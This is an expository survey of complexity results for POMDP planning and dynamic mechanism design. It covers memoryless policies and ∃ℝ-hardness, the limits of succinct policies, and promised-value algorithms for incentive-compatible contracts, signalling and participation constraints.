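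A memoryless planner can't remember how the coin landed, so it has to randomise separately in each round. If it chooses $a$ with probability $p$ in the first round and $q$ in the second, it earns $pq$, $1-p$ and $1-q$ in the three models. The best choice is $p=q$ with $p^2=1-p$, so $p=(\sqrt5-1)/2\approx0.618$, which guarantees about 0.382.

This optimal probability is irrational, so a list of fractions can't describe the best policy exactly. Over many rounds, the planner has to solve polynomial equations and inequalities of high degree. The complexity class ∃ℝ (the existential theory of the reals) consists of the problems that reduce to deciding whether such a system has a real solution. It contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Bovy and colleagues prove that memoryless planning for several models is ∃ℝ-complete, even for blind MDPs. Their proof treats the rounds as a team playing against an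 opponent who picks the model, where the team members can't coordinate their random choices.

For blind MDPs with several models, history-dependent planning is NP-complete, so memory makes the problem easier unless NP = ∃ℝ. With $n$ models, some mixture of $n$ action lists is always optimal, and a controller with $n$ memory states can draw one of the lists at the start and store which one it drew. Deciding what such controllers can achieve is therefore NP-complete. If controllers are guaranteed only $0.99n$ memory states, or any other fixed fraction below $n$, the same problem is ∃ℝ-complete. With informative observations, $n$ memory states do not lower the complexity, because the controller may need all of them to record what it has observed.

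### Why fewer policies can be harder to search

How the parts of a policy depend on each other matters more to an algorithm than how many policies it has to consider. There are fewer memoryless policies, since each is also a history-dependent policy, but a memoryless policy has to use one entry for many histories that a history-dependent policy can treat separately. An improvement after one history may therefore do harm after another, as with the contract that has to serve two kinds of worker.

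Forbidding memory also prevents the planner from mixing policies. If the planner tosses a coin to choose between two memoryless policies, it has to remember the result, so the mixture generally isn't memoryless. Mixing two history-dependent policies does produce another history-dependent policy, which is why linear programming often works for such policies. Similarly, linear programmes are easy to solve when the unknowns can be fractions, but NP-hard when they must be whole numbers.

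| Problem | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| POMDP, one model | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| POMDP, worst of several models | PSPACE-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Blind MDP, worst of several models | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Mechanism for a patient agent | NP-hard to approximate | NP-hard to approximate |
| Mechanism for a myopic agent | Polynomial time | NP-hard to approximate |
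| Contracts for a far-sighted agent | Near-optimal in polynomial time | NP-hard to approximate |

### Computing one action at a time

A planner who wants to use the whole history could avoid the table if a short program could quickly compute each action from the observations so far. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves that for optimal POMDP policies such a program most likely doesn't exist, even if the planner has unlimited time to prepare it before the process starts.

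The assumption behind "most likely" is that the class Σ₂ᵖ is smaller than PSPACE, which researchers widely believe. Σ₂ᵖ consists of questions of the form "is there a short string $x$ such that for every short string $y$ a fast algorithm accepts the pair?" These questions switch from "there is" to "for all" only once, whereas QSAT can switch between them any number of times. Σ₂ᵖ contains NP and lies within PSPACE.

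The argument uses the POMDP built from a quantified formula, in which the planner sets some variables, coins set the others, and a policy with zero loss exists exactly when the formula is true:

1. Suppose that every POMDP has an optimal policy that some short program computes quickly.
2. The formula is then true exactly when there is a short program such that, for every sequence of coin tosses, the program's choices lead to an assignment that satisfies every clause.
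3. For a given program and a given sequence of tosses, this is easy to check by running the program once for each variable it has to set and then evaluating the formula.
4. The truth of any quantified formula is therefore a Σ₂ᵖ question, so PSPACE = Σ₂ᵖ.

The argument never mentions how anyone found the program. It rules out the program's existence, which is why precomputation doesn't help.

The theorem implies that, unless PSPACE = Σ₂ᵖ, no method can both choose actions quickly and use little memory for every POMDP. A complete table lets the planner look up each action quickly, but a formula with 20 coin tosses may require about a million entries for the last choice alone. Depth-first search needs little memory but may have to go through all the remaining histories before every move.

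A weaker assumption, that PSPACE does not equal NP, is enough to rule out small finite-state controllers. If every problem had an optimal controller with polynomially many memory states, one could guess that controller and calculate its value, so planning would be in NP and PSPACE would equal NP. But a program with just 40 bits of working memory can be in over a trillion memory states, so calculating its exact value may take too long. The proof for programs therefore has to quantify over all sequences of coin tosses instead.

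Accepting an approximately optimal policy doesn't help either. The reduction in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* produces POMDPs whose optimum is, for example, either above 280 or below 120. Suppose there were always a short, fast program for a policy worth at least half the optimum. If the optimum were above 280, this program would earn more than 140 on average, whereas no program could average even 120 if the optimum were below 120. A randomised algorithm could simulate the program many times to tell the cases apart, so the program would be a short proof that the optimum is above 280. All questions with proofs that can be checked this way belong to Σ₂ᵖ, so PSPACE would again equal Σ₂ᵖ.

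### Short mechanisms that are hard to find

Zhang and Conitzer similarly write that, if P ≠ NP, their hardness theorem rules out succinct representations of near-optimal mechanisms that a computer can evaluate efficiently. But unlike the theorem about POMDPs, theirs only rules out *finding* such representations quickly. The optimal mechanism in their hard instances is a fixed list of actions, so a principal with unlimited time for precomputation could find it by trying every list and then follow it without further calculation.

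The simulation argument for this conclusion assumes that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems quickly. For deterministic mechanisms, P ≠ NP is enough. The only randomness in these instances is the initial draw of a clause, so one could calculate such a mechanism's exact value by running it with an honest agent once for each clause.

Zhang and Conitzer's theorem leaves open whether other instances of their model lack any short near-optimal mechanism. The result for POMDPs gives an answer if the principal also has its own observations. Suppose the agent's interests are exactly opposed to the principal's, and the principal faces the POMDP built from a true quantified formula. An optimal mechanism then avoids all losses when the agent is honest. It must also avoid them when the agent always sends the same report, or the agent would gain by doing so. Fixing every report to that one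 in a short program for the mechanism would therefore give a short program for an optimal POMDP policy. So unless PSPACE = Σ₂ᵖ, some of these instances have no optimal mechanism with a short, fast program, however long the principal prepares.

### Auctions that resist every usable encoding

A mechanism can be too large to write out even without a history. Suppose a seller offers one buyer 30 items at the same time. Each item is independently worth one of two amounts to the buyer, and a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. The seller's information consists of two values and a probability for each item, or 90 numbers in total. But the buyer can have any of 2³⁰ (over a billion) combinations of values, and a table would need an outcome and a price for each.

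Deckelbaum, Tzamos and Daskalakis (2014), in *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design*, prove that no efficient algorithm can find an auction that maximizes expected revenue, even if the algorithm may describe the auction in any format that the seller can run in expected polynomial time. The seller may use lotteries, so the difficulty doesn't come from all-or-nothing choices. The auction doesn't have to be written as a table of reports and outcomes, and honesty doesn't have to be the buyer's best strategy. Zhang and Conitzer's argument is narrower because they estimate a mechanism's value by assuming that the agent tells the truth.

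The result of Deckelbaum and colleagues holds unless ZPP contains P^#P. ZPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve without error in expected polynomial time. P^#P is the class of problems that an algorithm could solve in polynomial time if it could count the satisfying assignments of any formula in a single step. Researchers think ZPP is very unlikely to contain P^#P, because P^#P contains NP and, by Toda's theorem, Σ₂ᵖ.

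Allowing lotteries makes the sequential sales problem of Papadimitriou and colleagues easier to solve, but the input to that problem lists every possible type of buyer. With independent items, the input is exponentially shorter than such a list.

As with dynamic mechanisms, the theorem is about computing a usable encoding, so it doesn't rule out the existence of a short one. It also applies only to exactly optimal auctions. Deckelbaum and colleagues conclude that sellers in such settings can at best hope for efficient approximations. For long-horizon dynamic mechanisms, however, even a good approximation is intractable in the worst case.

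## When a promised value can stand in for the history

In the two-year example, the company grants its research group extra holiday in the second year if the first-year report was bad. Instead of remembering the report, the company could record what it owes the group, which is 1 after a bad report and 0 after a good one. For several kinds of problem, a number like this can replace a history of any length, and polynomial-time algorithms can then compute a near-optimal policy one action at a time.

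### Remembering what was promised

The idea comes from economics. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, studied a principal who employs the same agent indefinitely. They showed that an optimal contract can use the agent's promised expected future utility as its state. The contract is then a fixed rule that maps the current promise to today's terms and tomorrow's promise.

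The principal has to keep its promises, so the agent's expected payoff today plus the discounted average of tomorrow's promises must equal the current promise. If later payoffs lose a tenth of their value per round, the principal can keep a promise of 10 by giving the agent 1 today and promising 10 again, since 1 + 0.9·10 = 10. It could also give nothing today and promise about 11.1.

The agent's decision today depends on today's terms and the value to it of each possible future, but not on how the principal will deliver that value. Once today is over, the principal wants the plan that is best for itself among those that deliver the promised value. If two histories lead to the same situation with the same promised value, the same plan is best after both. The promised value thus plays the same role as the belief in a POMDP.

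### Sets of payoffs instead of single values

Gan and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for a general model in which both parties may have private observations and take actions. They assume hindsight observability, meaning that at the end of each round, both parties learn the true state and everything that happened in the round. The agent still has private information when it reports, but only until the round ends.

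Backward induction in an MDP computes one number for each state. Here the algorithm computes a set of pairs, each giving an expected future payoff for the principal and one for the agent. The set contains every pair that some policy can bring about when the agent responds in its own interest. Gan and colleagues call this the inducible value set. Histories that end with the same state and action have the same set, because older events affect neither the future of the process nor what either party knows about it. With two states, two actions and 20 rounds, 77 sets are enough, compared with 733 billion entries in the full table.

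Consider the case in which the agent sees the state and the principal acts. Let $o$ be the previous state and action, and let $\mathbf w(s,\hat s,a)$ be the pair of future payoffs that the principal selects if the true state is $s$, the agent reports $\hat s$ and the principal takes action $a$. A pair $\mathbf v$ belongs to the set $\mathcal V_t(o)$ if there are action probabilities $\pi$ and promises $\mathbf w$ that meet three conditions. The first is that they produce $\mathbf v$ when the agent is honest:

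$$\mathbf v=\sum_s P(s\mid o)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\big[\mathbf r(s,a)+\mathbf w(s,s,a)\big],$$

where $\mathbf r(s,a)$ is the pair of immediate rewards. The second is incentive compatibility. For every true state $s$ and every false report $\hat s$,

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\big[r^A(s,a)+w^A(s,s,a)\big]\ \ge\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\big[r^A(s,a)+w^A(s,\hat s,a)\big].$$

Finally, the principal must be able to deliver what it promises, so $\mathbf w(s,\hat s,a)$ has to belong to $\mathcal V_{t+1}(s,a)$. The algorithm has already computed this set, because it works backwards from the last round.

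The first two conditions multiply action probabilities by promises, so they are not linear. Gan and colleagues make them linear by treating each product as a single unknown. If a promise must lie between 0 and 1 and the action has probability 0.3, the product must lie between 0 and 0.3. The same scaling works for any polygon of possible promises, so a linear programme can check whether a pair belongs to the set.

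When the agent also acts, the principal recommends an action, and the incentive condition must rule out every combination of a false report and disobedience.

### One backward step

Suppose everyone learns at the end of the first year how the research went. In the second year, the company can give the group any expected amount of holiday from 0 to 1 at no cost to itself. The second-year set therefore consists of all pairs $(0,w)$ with $w$ between 0 and 1.

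For the first year, let $x_G$ and $x_B$ be the probabilities of a raise after a good and a bad report, and let $w_G$ and $w_B$ be the holiday promised to an honest group in each case. The company can promise a group that lied nothing, since this is the strongest deterrent. Honesty then requires

$$x_G+w_G\ge x_B\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_B+w_B\ge x_G.$$

The company gains $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(x_G-x_B)$. To gain 1, it must give a raise only after a good report, so $x_G=1$ and $x_B=0$. The second condition then requires $w_B=1$, while $w_G$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The group's average payoff is $\tfrac12(x_G+w_G+x_B+w_B)$, which ranges from 1 to 1.5.

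The table gives the group's possible payoffs for three levels of the company's gain. The last column shows what is possible if first-year progress stays secret. The holiday can then depend only on the report, so both reports must be worth the same to the group.

| Company's gain | Group's payoff if progress is revealed | Group's payoff if progress stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
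| ½ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |

The pairs form a hexagon when drawn on a plane if progress is revealed, and a smaller diamond if it isn't. The company can gain 1 in either case, but the difference would matter if another year came before these two. A company that already owed the group 1.5 could still gain 1 if progress were revealed, but only 0.75 if it stayed secret.

### Rounding without disturbing the incentives

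The sets are polygons, and the number of corners can grow quickly as the algorithm works backwards. Rounding both payoffs to a grid would limit this growth, but rounding the agent's payoff is risky. The agent may be exactly indifferent between honesty and a lie, so even a tiny change could make it lie.

Gan and colleagues therefore round only the principal's payoff. Their algorithm draws parallel lines across the polygon at principal payoffs of 0, $\delta$, $2\delta$ and so on. On each line, it solves two linear programmes to find the points where the agent's payoff is smallest and largest. It adds the two points where the agent's payoff is lowest and highest across the whole polygon, then replaces the polygon with the smallest convex polygon that contains all these points. For every pair in the original polygon, the new one contains a pair that gives the agent exactly the same payoff and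 the principal at most $\delta$ less.

For example, if the lines are 0.4 apart, they cut the hexagon at company gains of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The new polygon stops at 0.8, so the company loses 0.2, but every remaining pair is still compatible with exact honesty.

The losses add up over the rounds, so the algorithm sets $\delta=\varepsilon/T$ to keep the total loss within $\varepsilon$. For example, with 20 rounds, rewards between 0 and 1 in each round and a permitted loss of 0.5, there are 801 lines, and the 77 polygons require about 124,000 linear programmes. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model, the horizon and $1/\varepsilon$.

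### Computing actions during play

The backward pass gives the principal's best value but no policy. To act, the principal uses the sets in the forward direction:

1. It chooses the pair in the first set with the highest payoff for itself.
2. It solves a linear programme that splits this pair into action probabilities for the current round and promises for every possible outcome of the round.
3. It receives the report and draws an action.
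4. When the round ends and the truth comes out, it keeps the promise that matches what happened, discards the rest and returns to step 2.

In the example, the company starts with the pair (1, 1). In the linear programme's solution, it gives a raise after a good report and none after a bad one. It promises a full holiday to a group that honestly reported bad progress, and nothing otherwise. In the second year, the company needs to know only the promise.

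The principal solves one linear programme per round and stores one pair of payoffs, along with the last state and action. To find the action for an arbitrary history, it repeats these steps along that history, solving at most $T$ linear programmes. The polygons and this procedure together succinctly represent a policy whose table would be exponentially large. The policy is exactly incentive compatible and within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

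### When a lie stays secret

A single promised value is enough because a past lie gives the agent no lasting advantage. After each round, the principal knows everything the agent knows, so it can calculate what any future plan is worth to the agent, whether or not the agent lied. In Zhang and Conitzer's model, by contrast, only the agent ever sees the state. An agent that lied in an earlier round still knows something the principal doesn't, and may value a plan more than an honest agent would.

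Suppose progress lasts into the second year and never becomes public. A group with good progress has more time to enjoy a holiday and values it at 2, while a group with bad progress still values it at 1. The company's old plan now fails, because a group with good progress would give up a raise worth 1 for a holiday worth 2. Making the holiday less likely doesn't help, since any chance of a holiday that compensates a group with bad progress is worth twice as much to a group with good progress. The company can gain at most ½, which it can get by ignoring the report.

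Suppose the company can also offer a training course, worth 1 to a group with bad progress and nothing to a group with good progress. If it offers the course after a bad report, neither group gains by lying and the company gains 1 again. The holiday and the course both keep a promise of 1 to an honest group with bad progress, but they are worth different amounts to a group that lied. The company therefore has to keep track of both the value to an honest group and the value to a group that lied.

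Phelan and Fernandes (1999) developed a general method for such cases in *A Recursive Formulation for Repeated Agency with History Dependence*. They point out that earlier models had no links between periods, either because private information was drawn afresh each time or because past hidden actions didn't affect the present. Everyone therefore knew how the agent would value any future contract. When periods are linked, the principal also needs a "threat-keeping constraint", which controls how much a plan is worth to an agent who has lied. The original company example doesn't need this constraint, even if progress stays secret, because first-year progress doesn't affect the second year.

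Carrying out a threat can hurt both sides. In an earlier note, *Recursive Optimal Mechanisms With History-Dependent, Privately-Observed Shocks*, Phelan observed that optimal mechanisms of this kind are generally inefficient after the fact. The principal may have to carry out a plan that both parties would like to replace, because the prospect of the better plan would have made an earlier lie attractive.

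If there is more than one possible state, the principal needs a separate promise for each state the agent might truly be in. With ten levels for each promise, two states give 100 combinations and 20 states give 10²⁰. The method is workable with two or three states, at least if the incentives need to hold only approximately. But the hard instances in Zhang and Conitzer's proof have one state for every clause of a formula, so 100 clauses would require more than 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Their theorem implies that no better way of storing the promises can make the general problem tractable unless P = NP.

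The agent's private information causes this growth, but lasting information on the principal's side also makes planning harder. In *Contracting over persistent information* (2020), the principal knows a lasting fact and rewards the agent by revealing it gradually. The contract needs only one promise, but it must also track the agent's belief about the fact, because the more the principal has revealed, the less it has left to offer as a reward. A belief over many possible facts again requires a large grid.

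### Revealing the clause

In the four-clause instance from the hardness proof, the principal sets $x_1$ and then $x_2$, and can earn at most 3/4 when the agent's interests are exactly opposed to the principal's.

Suppose that the clause becomes public after the first round. The principal can set $x_1$ to true without asking the agent anything. This satisfies the clause in two of the four cases. In the other two, the principal now knows the clause and chooses the value of $x_2$ that satisfies it:

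| Clause | After $x_1$ is set to true | Second action | Principal's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | satisfied | either | 1 |
| $x_1$ or not $x_2$ | satisfied | either | 1 |
| not $x_1$ or $x_2$ | unsatisfied | true | 1 |
| not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ | unsatisfied | false | 1 |

The principal's value rises from 3/4 to 1, even though the agent's interests have not changed and its reports are still worthless. With ten chained copies of this process, it rises from about 0.056 to 1. In general, revelation after the first round makes every instance in Zhang and Conitzer's proof trivial if each clause contains at least two different variables. The principal then needs to satisfy only the clause it has seen, rather than find one assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible.

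The same assumption would make an ordinary POMDP easy to solve. But a planner without an agent can rely on a weaker assumption, such as having a decoder that is only sometimes right.

### Why both parties must see the past

Gan and colleagues argue that the agent must also see the past, even if the principal, who designs the policy, knows everything.

In the earlier example, the principal sees the state but can only send signals to an agent with exactly opposed interests, so its best policy is to stay silent. If the agent has its own noisy observations, it faces a POMDP, and computing the principal's value is PSPACE-hard. Gan and colleagues describe an agent that observes nothing, which establishes only NP-hardness, but their general model allows the agent to have observations.

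To make the policy hard to compute as well, Gan and colleagues let the agent choose at the start between entering the POMDP, where the principal always earns nothing, and playing a guessing game. In the game, only the principal sees the result of a fair coin toss. The agent earns 1 for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, so without help it earns nothing on average. If the principal reveals the result with probability $x$, the agent earns $x$ on average, and the principal earns $1-x$.

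The principal wants the agent to choose the game but wants to reveal as little as possible. If the agent could earn 0.43 in the POMDP, the principal should reveal the coin 43% of the time and keep 0.57. The best signalling probability therefore equals the agent's value in the POMDP, so an algorithm that computed optimal signals on demand would also solve the POMDP.

### Agents who can only leave

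Promised values can even give the exact optimum if the agent has no private information. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2022) studies a principal who chooses all the actions in an MDP while the agent can leave at any time. Both know the state, so the only requirement is dynamic IR, which means the agent's expected future utility must never fall below zero.

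A streaming service signs up new customers in the first month. Half of them have to install equipment, which costs them ½. In the second month, the service can offer each customer a generous deal or an ordinary one. The generous deal is worth 1 to the customer and nothing to the service, and the ordinary deal is worth nothing to the customer and 1 to the service. Customers who need equipment will sign up only if the service promises them an expected value of ½ in the second month. The service can keep this promise by giving them the generous deal with probability ½ and the ordinary deal otherwise. Everyone else gets the ordinary deal, so the service earns an average of ½·½ + ½·1 = 0.75 per customer.

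The service would earn 0.5 if it kept no record of who had installed equipment, because it would have to offer everyone the same lottery. It would also earn 0.5 if it could not use lotteries, because it would have to give the generous deal to every customer who had installed equipment. Zhang and colleagues show that either restriction can cause a very large loss.

For each state, their algorithm relies on a curve that shows the most the principal can earn for any given promise to the agent. In the second month of the example, the curve is a straight line, since a promise of $w$ leaves the service with $1-w$. In general, the curve consists of straight pieces, and there may be exponentially many of them. An earlier algorithm approximated the curves in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. The exact algorithm never draws a whole curve and computes only the points it needs, using two kinds of calculation:

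- For a given promise $w$, it finds the most the principal can earn.
- For a given weight $\lambda$, it finds the policy that maximises the principal's payoff plus $\lambda$ times the agent's payoff.

The weighted problem resembles an ordinary MDP with a single reward, so the algorithm can treat each possible next state separately. If the best continuation from some state would make the agent leave, the algorithm instead looks up the most the principal can earn there with a promise of exactly zero. To find the principal's best payoff for any given promise, including zero, the algorithm searches for the weight at which the curve has the right slope, halving the range of possible weights at each step. Zhang and colleagues prove that polynomially many steps are enough, because the slopes can't be arbitrarily close together when the input has a limited number of digits.

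They call the existence of such an algorithm "highly counterintuitive". They knew of no other planning problem that includes all MDPs, requires memory and has an efficient exact algorithm. The same method also works when the principal wants to keep somebody *out*, for example by making gang membership unattractive at every stage. For an infinite horizon with discounting, the method gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy.

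### Promises in signalling and contracts

*Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* uses promised values in a setting where a sender advises a receiver. Both see the state, and in each round the sender also makes a private observation. Suppose a navigation app asks a driver to skip a shortcut that would save five minutes. The app stops giving advice if the driver disobeys, so the driver will agree if the app's later advice would save at least five minutes.

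A promise in this model is a lower bound on the receiver's future reward. The sender's advice depends only on the time, the state, its current private observation and the current promise. The history doesn't have to include the sender's earlier observations. The algorithm's policy earns the sender at least as much as the best policy that the receiver would always follow, but the receiver may be able to gain up to $\varepsilon$ by disobeying. Gan and colleagues' policy is instead exactly incentive compatible, but it may earn the principal up to $\varepsilon$ less than the best such policy.

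For contracts, Bollini and colleagues use a promise that exactly equals the agent's expected utility. A hidden action affects the future only through the state it leads to, which the principal sees, so past shirking gives the agent no private knowledge about the future. In their two-task example, the promise after the first task is 1/4 if the worker completed it and 0 otherwise.

Their algorithm first finds a policy that earns at least the optimum but is only approximately incentive compatible. They then convert it into one that is exactly incentive compatible, at a small cost to the principal. The idea is easiest to see with one round. Suppose the agent can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by abandoning the recommended action. The principal gives the agent a further share $\alpha$ of whatever profit remains after the original payment. The agent may still choose a different action, but only if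 the extra profit share makes up for what it loses elsewhere. Let $U_P(a)$ be the principal's original profit from the recommended action $a$, and $U_P(a')$ its original profit from the agent's new choice $a'$. Then

$$U_P(a')\ \ge\ U_P(a)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the agent's choice reduces the profit by at most 0.01, and the principal gives away 1% of what remains. If the original profit was 1, the principal keeps more than 0.98, and the agent now does exactly what is best for itself. Bollini and colleagues extend this kind of conversion to policies that run over many rounds.

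### Several agents and no final round

Gan and Majumdar extend the method to an infinite horizon and any number of agents. A coordinator privately recommends an action to each agent in every round.

With discounting, a single planner can ignore the distant future and lose little, but this can fail with several agents. In Gan and Majumdar's example, two players can cooperate or defect, and the game ends as soon as either defects. If later rewards lose a third of their value per round, lasting cooperation is an equilibrium, because a player who defects gives up all later rewards. If the game has a last round, however distant, both players defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

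A payoff is possible today only if the promised payoffs behind it are possible tomorrow, so the sets of possible payoffs must be self-consistent. Gan and Majumdar compute the largest sets with this property by repeatedly updating estimates of them. Underestimating the sets would miss good equilibria, and overestimating them would allow promises that nobody could keep.

Each agent needs its own promise, so the sets have $n+1$ dimensions for $n$ agents and a coordinator. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in

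$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\delta\,(1-\gamma)}\right)^{n+1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the coordinator's permitted loss, $\delta$ is the amount an agent may gain by disobeying, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this expression is a billion for two agents and 10¹⁸ for five. If the agents move in turn, a different algorithm takes time polynomial in $n$ for fixed accuracy and discounting.

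Allowing small gains from disobedience is necessary here, because even a constant-factor approximation is NP-hard if the incentives must hold exactly. For finite horizons, Gan and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for a fixed number of agents with approximate incentives, but they leave open the case of exact incentives for several agents. Their rounding method slices a two-dimensional set and doesn't extend to more dimensions.

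In November 2026 Gan and Mandal adapted the method to MDPs that have no agent but limit the expected future cost after every history. The promise is a pair of future reward and future cost. In their example, where a process passes through $s_1$ or $s_2$ before reaching $s_3$, the planner arrives at $s_3$ with a target of (0, 0) or (1, 1) and no longer needs to know which of the two states came before. Exact targets might need more and more digits as the process continues, so the algorithm rounds them. This rounding is one reason it may exceed the cost limits slightly.

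| Work | What the parties observe | Principal's or planner's value | Incentives or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | Both may have private observations, and everything is revealed after each round | Within ε of the optimum | Exact |
| Zhang and colleagues | Both always see the state | Exact optimum | Exact, but the agent can only stay or leave |
| *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* | Both see the state, and the sender also makes private observations | At least the optimum | Within ε |
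| Bollini and colleagues | Both see the state, but the agent's actions are hidden | Close to the optimum | Exact after conversion |
| Gan and Majumdar | Everyone sees the state, and recommendations become public after each round | Within ε of the optimum | Within δ |
| Gan and Mandal | The planner sees the state | Within ε of the optimum | Cost limits hold within δ |

### Learning an unknown model or belief

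These algorithms all need to know the transition probabilities. Gan and colleagues also consider a principal who must learn them by repeating the whole process. A small error in the estimated probabilities changes every policy's value only slightly, but it can turn an incentive-compatible policy into one that rewards lying. The set of permitted policies can therefore change abruptly, and so can the best value. Their learning algorithm avoids this by allowing the agent a small gain from lying, and it relies on the agent to be honest while the principal learns. Over $K$ repetitions, each party's total loss grows roughly like $K^{2/3}$, so eight times as many repetitions roughly halve the average loss.

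The agent's own beliefs can also be lasting private information. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies a sender who doesn't know the receiver's initial belief about how likely each state is. A new state is drawn each period. The sender first learns the receiver's belief by a form of binary search, rather than keeping a promise for every possible belief. It chooses signals so that the receiver's action reveals which side of a threshold the belief is on. A receiver who plans ahead might act deceptively to get better information later, so the sender waits several periods before using what it has learned. If the receiver discounts the future, a long enough delay makes any deception that lowers its current payoff unprofitable. Over $T$ periods, the sender's average shortfall from the best it could do if it knew the belief is then at most a constant times $(\log T)^2/T$.
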